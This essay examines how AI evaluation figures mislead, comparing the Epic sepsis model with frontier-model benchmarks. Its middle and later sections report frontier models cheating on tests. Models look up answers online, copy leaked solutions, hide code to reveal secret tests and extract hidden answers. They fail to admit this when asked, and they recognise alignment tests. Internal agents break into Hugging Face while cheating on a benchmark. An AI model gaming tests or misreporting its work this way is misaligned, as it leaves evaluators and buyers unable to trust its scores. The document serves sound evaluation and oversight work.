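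Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for contamination on a mathematics contest, AIME 2025, and found no clear evidence of it. Only models released after 6 February 2025 could have trained on the contest's problems. If this had helped them, they should have done better on AIME than their scores on an older test, MATH-500, would predict. Among the 90 models compared, the newer ones did slightly better than predicted, but the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.15). The study can't rule out a modest effect, and an average over many models could hide one that had memorized the test. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that contamination explains most of the progress on every public benchmark.

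### Looking up the answer during the test

A model can also find an answer that was never in its training data. Hamin and Edelman explain in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that even a brand-new benchmark doesn't prevent this. They work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, and used an AI model to search the centre's records of past tests for such cases.

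One of these tests was Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions in which the goal is to find a secret string of characters. Competitors often publish walkthroughs afterwards. NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 got the solution to a puzzle online, and one in which o3 did. On two of 498 SWE-bench Verified problems, o3 fetched a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair and read how the programmers had fixed the problem. This had a tiny effect on its score. NIST had allowed internet access because the models needed to install other software to do the work.

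Answers can also be left in the test environment. NIST's staff discovered that they had left a Cybench solution in a configuration file that the models could open. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, found that some models taking SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. It then stopped using the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

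Anthropic has corrected its own published scores for this reason. The BrowseComp benchmark asks questions whose answers a model must search for on the web, but the model shouldn't find the benchmark's answer key. In a revised system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that an improved detection method flagged 11 solutions that the model had reached in unintended ways. The company blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic did the same with another 11 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model got 5 right the second time, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

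These corrections are too small to change anyone's opinion of the models, but they show how often a model can answer a leaked question without using the leaked answer. It succeeded in 13 of 22 cases, so marking every leaked answer wrong would have overstated how much the leaks raised the score. BrowseComp is only one benchmark, though, and a model that can find an answer key may also be unusually good at finding the answer itself.

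All these leaks tend to inflate scores. This hurts a buyer who wants to know how well a model writes software, because the model looks better than it is. In a test for dangerous capabilities, an inflated score is a safer mistake, since it would lead a developer to add safeguards too early rather than too late.

### What the remedies miss

Evaluators can deal with inputs that encode the answer by using a time cut-off, as Kamran and colleagues did. The cut-off removes every score that came after a doctor's order, but clinical suspicion can affect the data before then. A worried nurse may check a patient's blood pressure more often, and a model might learn from this. The cut-off can also be too strict. Among sepsis patients who received antibiotics, a quarter had them ordered more than eleven hours before meeting the criteria for sepsis. Some of their doctors may have been treating an ordinary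 infection, in which case a later sepsis warning would have given them new information.

Time cut-offs also work for frontier models if the evaluator uses only questions written after the model's training data ends. However, the evaluator has to trust the developer's stated end date. A new question may also closely resemble an old one, and a model with web access can look up recently published answers.

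Freshly written questions avoid most contamination. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested this by hiding parts of questions that models should not be able to work out from the rest, then asking the models to fill them in. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. The models still guessed some hidden parts of the new questions, perhaps because the generated questions follow patterns.

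Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but the results are harder to interpret. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on 89 programming tasks and 62.5% on modified versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The drops may mean that the models had learned the originals too well, or that the modified tasks are harder.

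New questions can also be flawed. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which its probes had found much less contamination and no model could recite a complete solution. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had separately judged 15% to 24% of them unsolvable, in some cases because the tests demanded exact names that a model could only guess or remember. Such tests reward memory, so even if a benchmark starts out uncontaminated, models will do better on it once the solutions have entered their training data.

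Keeping questions private slows this process. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write for it and that it does not publish in full, though it says they are expensive. Privacy also stops outsiders from finding flaws in the questions. Outsiders found many of the problems described here only because the benchmarks were public.

To catch look-ups, evaluators can instead read the transcript, the record of everything the model wrote and did during the test. Transcripts show web searches, but they usually don't reveal when a model answers from memory. GPT-5.2's remark about version 4.1 was a lucky exception. Transcripts are also too long and numerous for people to read them all, so evaluators search them with AI models, which miss some cases. Anthropic's first detection method missed 9 unintended solutions in one set of Sonnet 4.6 results, and NIST warns that its own method may have missed some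 too.

Asking a model whether it looked up the answers doesn't help much. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) searched its hacking tests for attempts to solve a task by forbidden means, such as looking up solutions or attacking systems outside the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined made such attempts. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI regards its figures as minimums. The models did not reliably admit to these attempts when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention them. AISI's staff therefore also review transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and they believe that undetected cheating has not inflated their reported scores.

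NIST recommends that evaluators share their transcripts so that others can look for what the first reviewers missed. But publishing transcripts can undermine the other remedies for leaked answers, because a transcript may contain the questions and full solutions, which developers scraping the web may then collect as training data. NIST suggests releasing solution files only on request.

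## Checking the metric, the threshold and the test set-up

An evaluation's headline figure can mislead readers even when the evaluation uses a sensible label and leaks no answers. Much depends on which figure the evaluator reports, which runs they count and what software surrounds the model.

### Why most sepsis alerts are false

PPV, the share of alerts that concern a patient with sepsis, depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of all patients who have the condition:

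PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all patients who both have sepsis and trigger an alert. The denominator is that share plus the share of all patients who trigger an alert without having sepsis.

Michigan's 2021 figures were a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a prevalence of 6.6%. They give a numerator of 0.022 and a denominator of 0.181, so the PPV is 12%, the same as the researchers got by counting alerts.

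ESM v2 has a much higher AUROC than the version tested at Michigan, but its PPV is hardly higher. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested it at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, and reported an AUROC of 0.86 in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Sensitivity was 62% and specificity 87.6%, but only 3.3% of hospitalizations involved sepsis. Out of every 1,000 hospitalizations, the model flagged about 20 of the 33 with sepsis and 120 of the 967 without it, which gives a PPV of about 14.5%.

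The difference in prevalence explains most of this. If sepsis had been as common at Tufts as at Michigan, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a PPV of 26%. To reach a PPV of 50% at Tufts's actual prevalence, the model would need a specificity of about 98%. A hospital can't work any of this out from an AUROC, because the AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence.

Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between groups of patients. Tufts patients over 69 had sepsis ten times as often as those under 34, which by itself would raise the PPV, but their PPV was lower (13.7% compared with 22.9%) because specificity was only 68% in the older group and 99% in the younger. The AUROC among patients over 69 was 0.75, and more than half of the sepsis cases were in this group. Some of the overall AUROC of 0.86 therefore probably comes from giving old patients higher scores than young ones,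 and a nurse could rank patients by age without software.

### One score per patient, or every score

The Tufts team mainly wanted to find out how much the result depends on the unit researchers count. The team used 31,951 hospitalizations and emergency visits from August to October 2024, of which 1,049 involved sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. The model produced a score every 15 minutes, but clinicians did not see the scores. The team set the threshold at 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

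Tuttle and colleagues first evaluated the model per patient, as most clinical studies do. They used the model's highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and its highest score of the whole stay for patients without it.

They then scored the model per prediction. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. They calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. Finally, they repeated this with a feature many hospitals use, which mutes further alerts about a patient for a set time after the first, in this case eight hours.

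| How the team scored the model | AUROC | PPV | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Per prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |
| Per prediction, with repeat alerts muted | 0.53 | not given | not given |

The patients, the model and the definition of sepsis are the same in all three rows.

Taking the highest score inflates the result partly because it hides false alarms. Suppose a patient triggers alerts on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, then develops sepsis on Friday, a few hours after a fourth alert. Per-patient scoring counts only alerts from the eight hours before sepsis begins, so it records one success and no false alarms, although staff went to the bedside three times for nothing. The researchers also need to know when the sepsis began to pick out those eight hours, and nobody on the ward knows that in advance.

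A patient with more scores also tends to have a higher maximum score. Half of the Tufts patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, time for about 19 scores, whereas the eight hours before the onset of sepsis have room for 32. If a useless model gave one patient 32 random scores and another patient 19, the highest of the 51 would belong to the first patient 32 times out of 51, for an AUROC of 0.63 on such pairs. The real effect must be smaller, because a patient's successive scores resemble one another, many patients develop sepsis less than eight hours after arriving, and patients without sepsis who stay for days have more chances of a high score, which lowers the AUROC.

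Per-prediction scoring also has faults. It counts an alert nine hours before onset as false, though a doctor might find it useful. If a patient's score stays above 25 for six hours, it can count six false alerts where staff might see only one. Muting later alerts prevents this overcounting but also silences useful ones. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early, which then mutes the alert that would have come at the right time. The 0.53 may understate the model's usefulness in these cases, since a nurse who dismissed an alert at noon still remembers it at four.

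The gap between the two methods was also smaller at four health systems where Wong and colleagues, cited by Tuttle and colleagues, tested v2. Using a period of 12 hours instead of eight, they got AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 per hospitalization and 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction. One possible reason for the difference is that the Tufts team compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and scores were also highest soon after arrival. Pooling all hours counts this pattern in the model's favor, which the Tufts method avoids. The 0.62 is therefore one hospital group's result by a demanding method. It doesn't show that v2 is no better than v1, because Michigan's 0.63 for v1 was calculated per patient.

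### Epic's reply about the threshold

Epic objected to Michigan's low threshold on the grounds that the right threshold depends on who receives the alerts. In the statement that Jercich quotes, the company says a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", while a higher one, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses.

The threshold Michigan chose could explain the low PPV. A higher threshold usually raises PPV, because the patients who still trigger an alert are those with the highest risk scores. But a higher threshold can only lower sensitivity, and at a threshold of 6 the model was already missing two-thirds of the sepsis cases. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUROC of 0.63, because the AUROC takes every possible threshold into account.

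A rough calculation shows what a higher threshold might have done. It assumes that the scores of patients with and without sepsis, on some suitable scale, follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give an AUROC of 0.63. At a specificity of 83%, this predicts a sensitivity of 31%, close to the 33% observed at Michigan. If the threshold were raised until only 5% of patients without sepsis triggered an alert, sensitivity would fall to about 12% and PPV would rise only to about 15%. Staff would get far fewer alerts, but most would still be false, and the model would miss nearly nine in ten sepsis cases.

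Real scores may perform better than this at the top of the range. Becker's Hospital Review describes a study of data from 2019 and 2020 in which Epic's model was more accurate than older sepsis scores at the highest thresholds, though it missed more cases and gave later warnings. A hospital that wants a few reliable alerts could reasonably prefer Epic's model. An AUROC would not show this advantage, because it also covers thresholds that no hospital would use. Epic's complaint would have been more convincing if the company had given the sensitivity and PPV at the threshold it thought Michigan should have used.

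Epic also told TechTarget, in *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, that the study left out the fine-tuning a hospital has to do before using the model. Fine-tuning could mean choosing a threshold, which would leave the AUROC at 0.63. If it instead means refitting the model's weights to local patients, the AUROC could well improve, but then a hospital needs to know whether Epic's advertised range came from a model refitted in this way.

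The model flagged 183 sepsis patients whom staff treated late. Epic counted these patients in the model's favor, while the researchers, according to Healthcare Innovation, presented them as 7% of sepsis cases. Neither description includes the staff time needed to find them. The model flagged about 38 hospitalizations for each of the 183. Over the 46 weeks of the study, it flagged roughly 150 hospitalizations a week, four of which belonged to this group. If staff spent ten minutes at the bedside for each flagged hospitalization, finding each of these patients would take more than six hours.

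That might be worthwhile if earlier treatment saved many of the 183 patients, which the study could not show. The 7% slightly understates the model's usefulness, because the total includes patients whom doctors treated promptly and who needed no alert. But the model found the 183 at a threshold of 6, which Epic called too low. A higher threshold would have found fewer of them, so Epic can't reject that threshold and still credit the model with all 183.

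### Partial and full credit

People who test frontier models also have to turn many results into a single number. OSWorld 2.0 is a benchmark of 108 tasks in which a model operates a desktop computer. In one task, the model has to file an expense claim, which involves reading the company's policy, finding receipts in an email inbox, checking them against a bank account, and noticing a new message that changes the claim. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

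An automated grader checks the final state of the computer against a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average, and gives each task a score from 0 to 1. Evaluators then summarize the scores in two ways. *RSIAgent* (2026), which tests a system on this benchmark, gives the formulas, where N is the number of tasks and sᵢ is the score on task i:

Partial credit = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Full credit = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

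A model that scores 0.9 on every task gets 90% if partial credit is allowed and 0% if only perfect scores count. A model that completes half the tasks perfectly and fails the rest completely gets 50% under either metric.

The best model in the June 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% partial credit and 20.6% full credit. The choice of metric can change the ranking. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit (49.5% to 48.9%) but much lower on full credit (13.0% to 18.2%). None of the models the team plotted completed any of the longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes.

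Full credit is the natural measure for someone who wants to hand over a job without checking it afterwards. An expense claim with the wrong amount is useless even if the other boxes are correct. But full credit gives zero both to a model that did nothing and to one that missed only the last check, so the benchmark's designers added partial credit. Someone who plans to review and finish the work may find the partial-credit score more informative, as long as the checkpoints roughly match the effort the model saves.

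Full credit is also very sensitive to grader mistakes. If each of 27 checks wrongly rejected a correct result 1% of the time, independently of the others, a flawless run would fail about 24% of the time. The designers looked for such errors by having people and several models attempt the tasks, but such errors are common on other benchmarks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that graders had marked as failures on five benchmarks, including the first OSWorld, and found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In most of these cases the grader had rejected an acceptable result. In the others the task was impossible, such as one that asked for the battery level of a machine that had no battery data. The audit covered only failures, so it can't show how often graders accept bad work.

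Developers can easily report both full and partial credit. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), the report on a computer-use model, gives 21.2% full and 53.3% partial credit for the model's largest version. Readers should also check which tasks the total includes. *RSIAgent* reports results for the 82 tasks that run offline and counts a task that failed to start as a zero. The paper discloses both choices, but its scores aren't directly comparable with scores on all 108 tasks.

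### Runs in which the model cheated

Evaluators also have to decide how to count runs in which the model broke the rules. This choice usually changes a score by a point or two, but for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol it changed the result by a factor of more than twenty.

METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon does not measure how long a model can keep working. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day.

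METR says a model is cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its draft submissions to reveal what the secret tests checked. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
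|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

There is an argument for each rule. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, so METR normally records a failure. But the model might have succeeded honestly if it had been unable to cheat, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Leaving the runs out, which seems neutral, left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of that interval is more than a year of non-stop work. Counting the runs as successes measures the model's ability to get past a test rather than its programming skill, though that ability matters for some purposes.

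METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend, that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing ones. It also noted that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so they, like the choice of scoring rule, could have changed the result.

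A developer could publish only one of these three numbers without lying, but its readers could not know that the others existed unless it also reported how many runs involved cheating and how it counted them.

### The best of several versions

In the Tufts study, taking each patient's highest score made the model look better. A developer can get a similar benefit by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result.

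*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each chatbot's strength from which opponents it beat and how strong they were. Some companies could enter several private versions under false names and choose which to make public. The researchers counted 27 private entries from Meta between January and March 2025, when it was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period.

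The rating of any one version is partly luck, since it depends on which users happened to vote. The version with the highest rating has probably had good luck as well as good quality, so its rating is too high on average, even if every version is equally good. In symbols, if β̂₁ to β̂_N are the estimated strengths of N equally good versions, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

for any single version k, as long as N is at least 2 and the estimates vary.

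To test this on the real site, the researchers entered the same model twice without telling the operators. The two copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also ran a simulation, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. It is therefore safer to rely on the real entries.

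LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals of the two copies overlap, so the 17-point difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it keeps the higher of two ratings. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so by a standard calculation, the best of 27 identical models would score roughly 20 points too high through luck alone. More votes after release should shrink this part of the gain.

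LMArena also says any provider may enter as many versions as the site has room for. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found no private entries from academic laboratories and suspect only some developers knew they could enter versions privately. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers could not see the ratings of Meta's private versions, so the study doesn't show how much Meta gained.

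Some of the benefit from choosing among versions is real, because if 27 versions differ in quality and the company releases the one that people like most, users get a better chatbot. The operators made this argument in a statement quoted by The Decoder. It holds only if the company releases the version it tested. Since at least April 2026 Arena, as the site is now called, has required providers to confirm in writing that they do so. Even then, a version chosen for its appeal to Arena's voters may be no better at anything else.

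The same bias appears on ordinary benchmarks. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, with ten attempts at each question, to estimate how well a user could do by always picking the best model for each question. Picking the model with the best average over those few attempts overstated accuracy by up to 8.7%. They also argue that a single attempt understates what a user can get, because someone with a reliable way to check answers can generate several and keep a good one. A best-of-ten score can therefore be fair for a programmer with a thorough set of tests but misleading for a patient asking for medical advice, who has no such check. Developers should say how many attempts or versions they used to get the published number.

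### The software around the model

A frontier model under test runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, passes it information and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small two-dimensional games with no instructions, shows how much the harness can matter. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

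ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

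| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did better at the lowest effort setting than at the highest setting without it. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

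OpenAI had already explained the mechanism for an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest entries. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

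OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, and trains its models to work with them. This is a good argument for testing with a developer's own harness. ChatGPT doesn't discard the model's reasoning after every step, so a test that does can underrate the product people use. Epic made a similar argument when it said that Michigan had tested Epic's model without the usual tuning. OpenAI's argument is stronger because the company published results with and without the settings, and ARC Prize later ran its own comparison on a newer model.

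The argument applies only to people who use the model in the same way. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use, but a company whose own software drops the reasoning between steps won't benefit. Smaller differences in set-up can also change scores. On OSWorld 2.0, allowing Claude Opus 4.7 to take several actions at each step raised its full-credit score from 13.9% to 18.2%.

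Comparisons between models need to account for the harness each one used. OpenAI led its launch announcement for Astra with the 99.9%, and The Next Web reports that news stories, including its own, compared it with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. The Next Web also reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level. Astra's 99.9% therefore can't show that it is better at these games than a competitor tested with plainer software.

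The draft announcement that OpenAI sent to journalists also had a different figure from the published version. The draft gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, and the published version gave a higher result from a different effort setting. The change raised the figure only slightly, because all six adapter results lie between 96.7% and 99.9%. Readers can see this only because ARC Prize published every row of its results. Its leaderboard now lists results from both harnesses, with a label on each.

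## Finding out who could check the result, and on what terms

ARC Prize could publish both of Astra's scores because it had run the tests itself. For many of a developer's claims, no outsider has run the tests. When one has, the developer may have decided what they could test, how long they had and what they could publish, so an outside result means little until the reader knows those terms.

### Three years to the first independent test

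Any hospital that ran the Epic Sepsis Model could test it. The hospital's records held the model's scores and the patients' later outcomes, which are all a team needs to calculate an AUROC or a PPV. Michigan's researchers did not need the model's formula or Epic's training data.

Three years passed between the model's release in 2018 and the Michigan study's publication in June 2021. Some delay was unavoidable, because a hospital has to run the model for months before it has enough sepsis cases to evaluate it. But the study's last patients were admitted in October 2019, so analysis and publication took another 20 months. Hundreds of other hospitals were collecting the same kind of data, and any of them could have published first.

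Many hospitals test their models without publishing the results. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analyses a national survey in which 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of these, 61% said they had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% said they had checked for bias. These figures are self-reported, and a "check" could mean anything from a full study to a quick look at some alerts. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to have done one.

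A small hospital can't learn much about the model from its own data. If it has 3,000 admissions a year and 3% of them involve sepsis, it has only 90 cases. If the model catches 60% of those, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, which is too wide to tell a good model from a mediocre one. Relying on another hospital's result is risky too. When Wong and colleagues tested v2 at four health systems, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37.

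That study also shows the limits of a customer's access. All four health systems had adjusted v2 to their own patients before switching it on, so the researchers could not say how the unadjusted model performs. The ideal test would have run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the model for patient care. Independent testing also took at least as long to appear as it had for v1. Epic released v2 in 2022, and 731 hospitals were running it by August 2025, but the first independent test across several health systems came out in February 2026.

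Epic responded to criticism of v1 by saying that its customers had "complete transparency" and that each hospital's administrators could see the formula and inputs. That may be true for customers, but the documentation is proprietary, so patients and researchers elsewhere can't read it.

The vendor's figures for v2 are even harder to trace. Wong and colleagues give Epic's AUROC as 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, citing a Microsoft Teams call with two Epic employees in February 2025. Dutta and colleagues gave Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88. The small difference may have an innocent explanation, such as different test sites, but readers can't consult the call to check.

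### What outsiders can test at a frontier developer

Frontier models are easier to test in one respect, because anyone with an account can start on the day a model becomes public, without needing access to a hospital. An account is enough to check many claims about how well a model writes software or answers questions.

Public access to a model is not enough to evaluate its dangerous capabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the safeguards on a public model can hide what it can do. If the model doesn't help with a weapon, the evaluator can't easily tell whether it is unable to or the safeguards stopped it. The difference matters because someone may later find a way around the safeguards. Limits on use can also prevent an evaluator from running enough tests for a reliable result.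 And because the model is already public, any danger they find comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send text to the model and read its output. The developer may also let them see the model's written reasoning, switch off the model's external filters, or use a version without the training that teaches it to refuse requests. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets evaluators train it further on their own data. White-box access lets them read and alter the model's internal activity.

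A model's word probabilities can reveal answers that repeated questioning misses. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks the question 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, but one with access to the probabilities would find 0.1% next to that word on the first attempt. Long answers are harder to assess this way because the same content can be worded in many ways. Further training can reduce a model's refusals and bring out abilities it still has, which gives a better idea of the worst case.

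Developers have reasons to be cautious about granting such access. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use the probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and that a record of how an evaluator defeated the safeguards would help an attacker who got hold of it. They think developers can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. That approach seems plausible for a few trusted groups but not for everyone who might want to check a claim.

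Access to a model's reasoning can change how evaluators interpret a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly. Apollo set up a situation where high scores might lead OpenAI to withhold the model or remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, which is reassuring, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognized a test of its alignment, compared with none in the versions without the threat. Someone who saw only the answers would have missed this reason to question whether the model would behave the same way outside a test.

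Outsiders have rarely had such access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data or the inside of a model. Without training data, they have to infer contamination from a model's behavior. Brundage and colleagues also report that providers sometimes substitute a weaker version of the public model when their servers are overloaded, without telling the evaluator.

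An outsider who tests only released models also misses what happens inside the company. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, sometimes with more freedom than any customer's copy. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about a company's best-known product and still wrong about the company's overall risk. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Even thorough testing of OpenAI's public chatbot would not have covered those agents in that setting.

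Outsiders usually need the developer's cooperation to examine anything beyond the public product. METR lists 22 model evaluations and risk assessments on its website, and it worked with the developer on 19 of them. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. When a company publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek does, outsiders can retrain the model and examine its internals without asking permission, though they still can't see the training data.

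A three-year wait would make most outside tests of frontier models useless to buyers. METR's list includes nine OpenAI models in the 23 months from August 2024 to June 2026, counting only those METR evaluated. Michigan's result was still useful when it arrived because hospitals were still using v1, and more than 100 organizations were using it four years later. An equally late result for a frontier model would usually describe a model its developer had since replaced several times. It could still show whether the developer's reports tend to be reliable, but a customer choosing a model today needs an answer within weeks.

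### Who chooses the test, and how long it takes

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, gives the developers' view of outside testing in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). According to the report, outsiders can confirm a developer's evaluation by repeating it or reviewing its method, test the same claim with their own methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

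The sepsis case shows why it matters what kind of check an outsider did. Someone who repeated Epic's evaluation with the same patients and billing codes would presumably have confirmed Epic's numbers. A careful reviewer might have questioned the use of billing codes to define sepsis, but the Michigan researchers had to apply their own definition to show how much that choice mattered. If a system card reports that an outside group confirmed a result, the reader should find out whether the group was free to define success for itself.

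According to the Forum, developers bring in assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and should give them "only the minimum information necessary". Limiting the information protects trade secrets and keeps dangerous details from spreading. But it also leaves the developer to judge what is necessary, and an assessor can't ask for a document they don't know exists.

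OpenAI's playbook deals mainly with the quality of the test. It recommends that reports state which claim the test supports, the exact system tested, how much computing the evaluators used, and how they looked for cheating and contamination. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators of capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own tool, and advises them on getting a model's best performance. This is sensible, given how much a harness can change a score, but it means the developer helps shape the independent test. The playbook doesn't cover who pays for a test or who may publish the results.

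Time is often the tightest limit. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators can run existing tests in a week, but they usually need at least about three weeks to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

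Testing a model with too little time or computing tends to make it look safer than it is. OpenAI cites an AISI test on simulated computer networks in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. If evaluators find nothing alarming in a few days, they have shown only that any danger was not easy to find. Longer tests risk evaluating a version that nobody will use, because the developer may keep changing the model during the four weeks before release.

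### Who pays

The Colorado study that hospitals could consult before 2021 had a co-author employed by Epic. Evaluators of frontier AI models often have less obvious ties to developers. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens. A grant could replace the tokens, but only the developer can provide early access to an unreleased model, so an evaluator that annoys a developer risks losing the access it most needs.

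Accenture, a consulting company, has more conventional ties to Anthropic. Anthropic chose it as its first "embedded" evaluator, one that works inside the company, and pays it directly. According to Tom's Guide, the two companies have also run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

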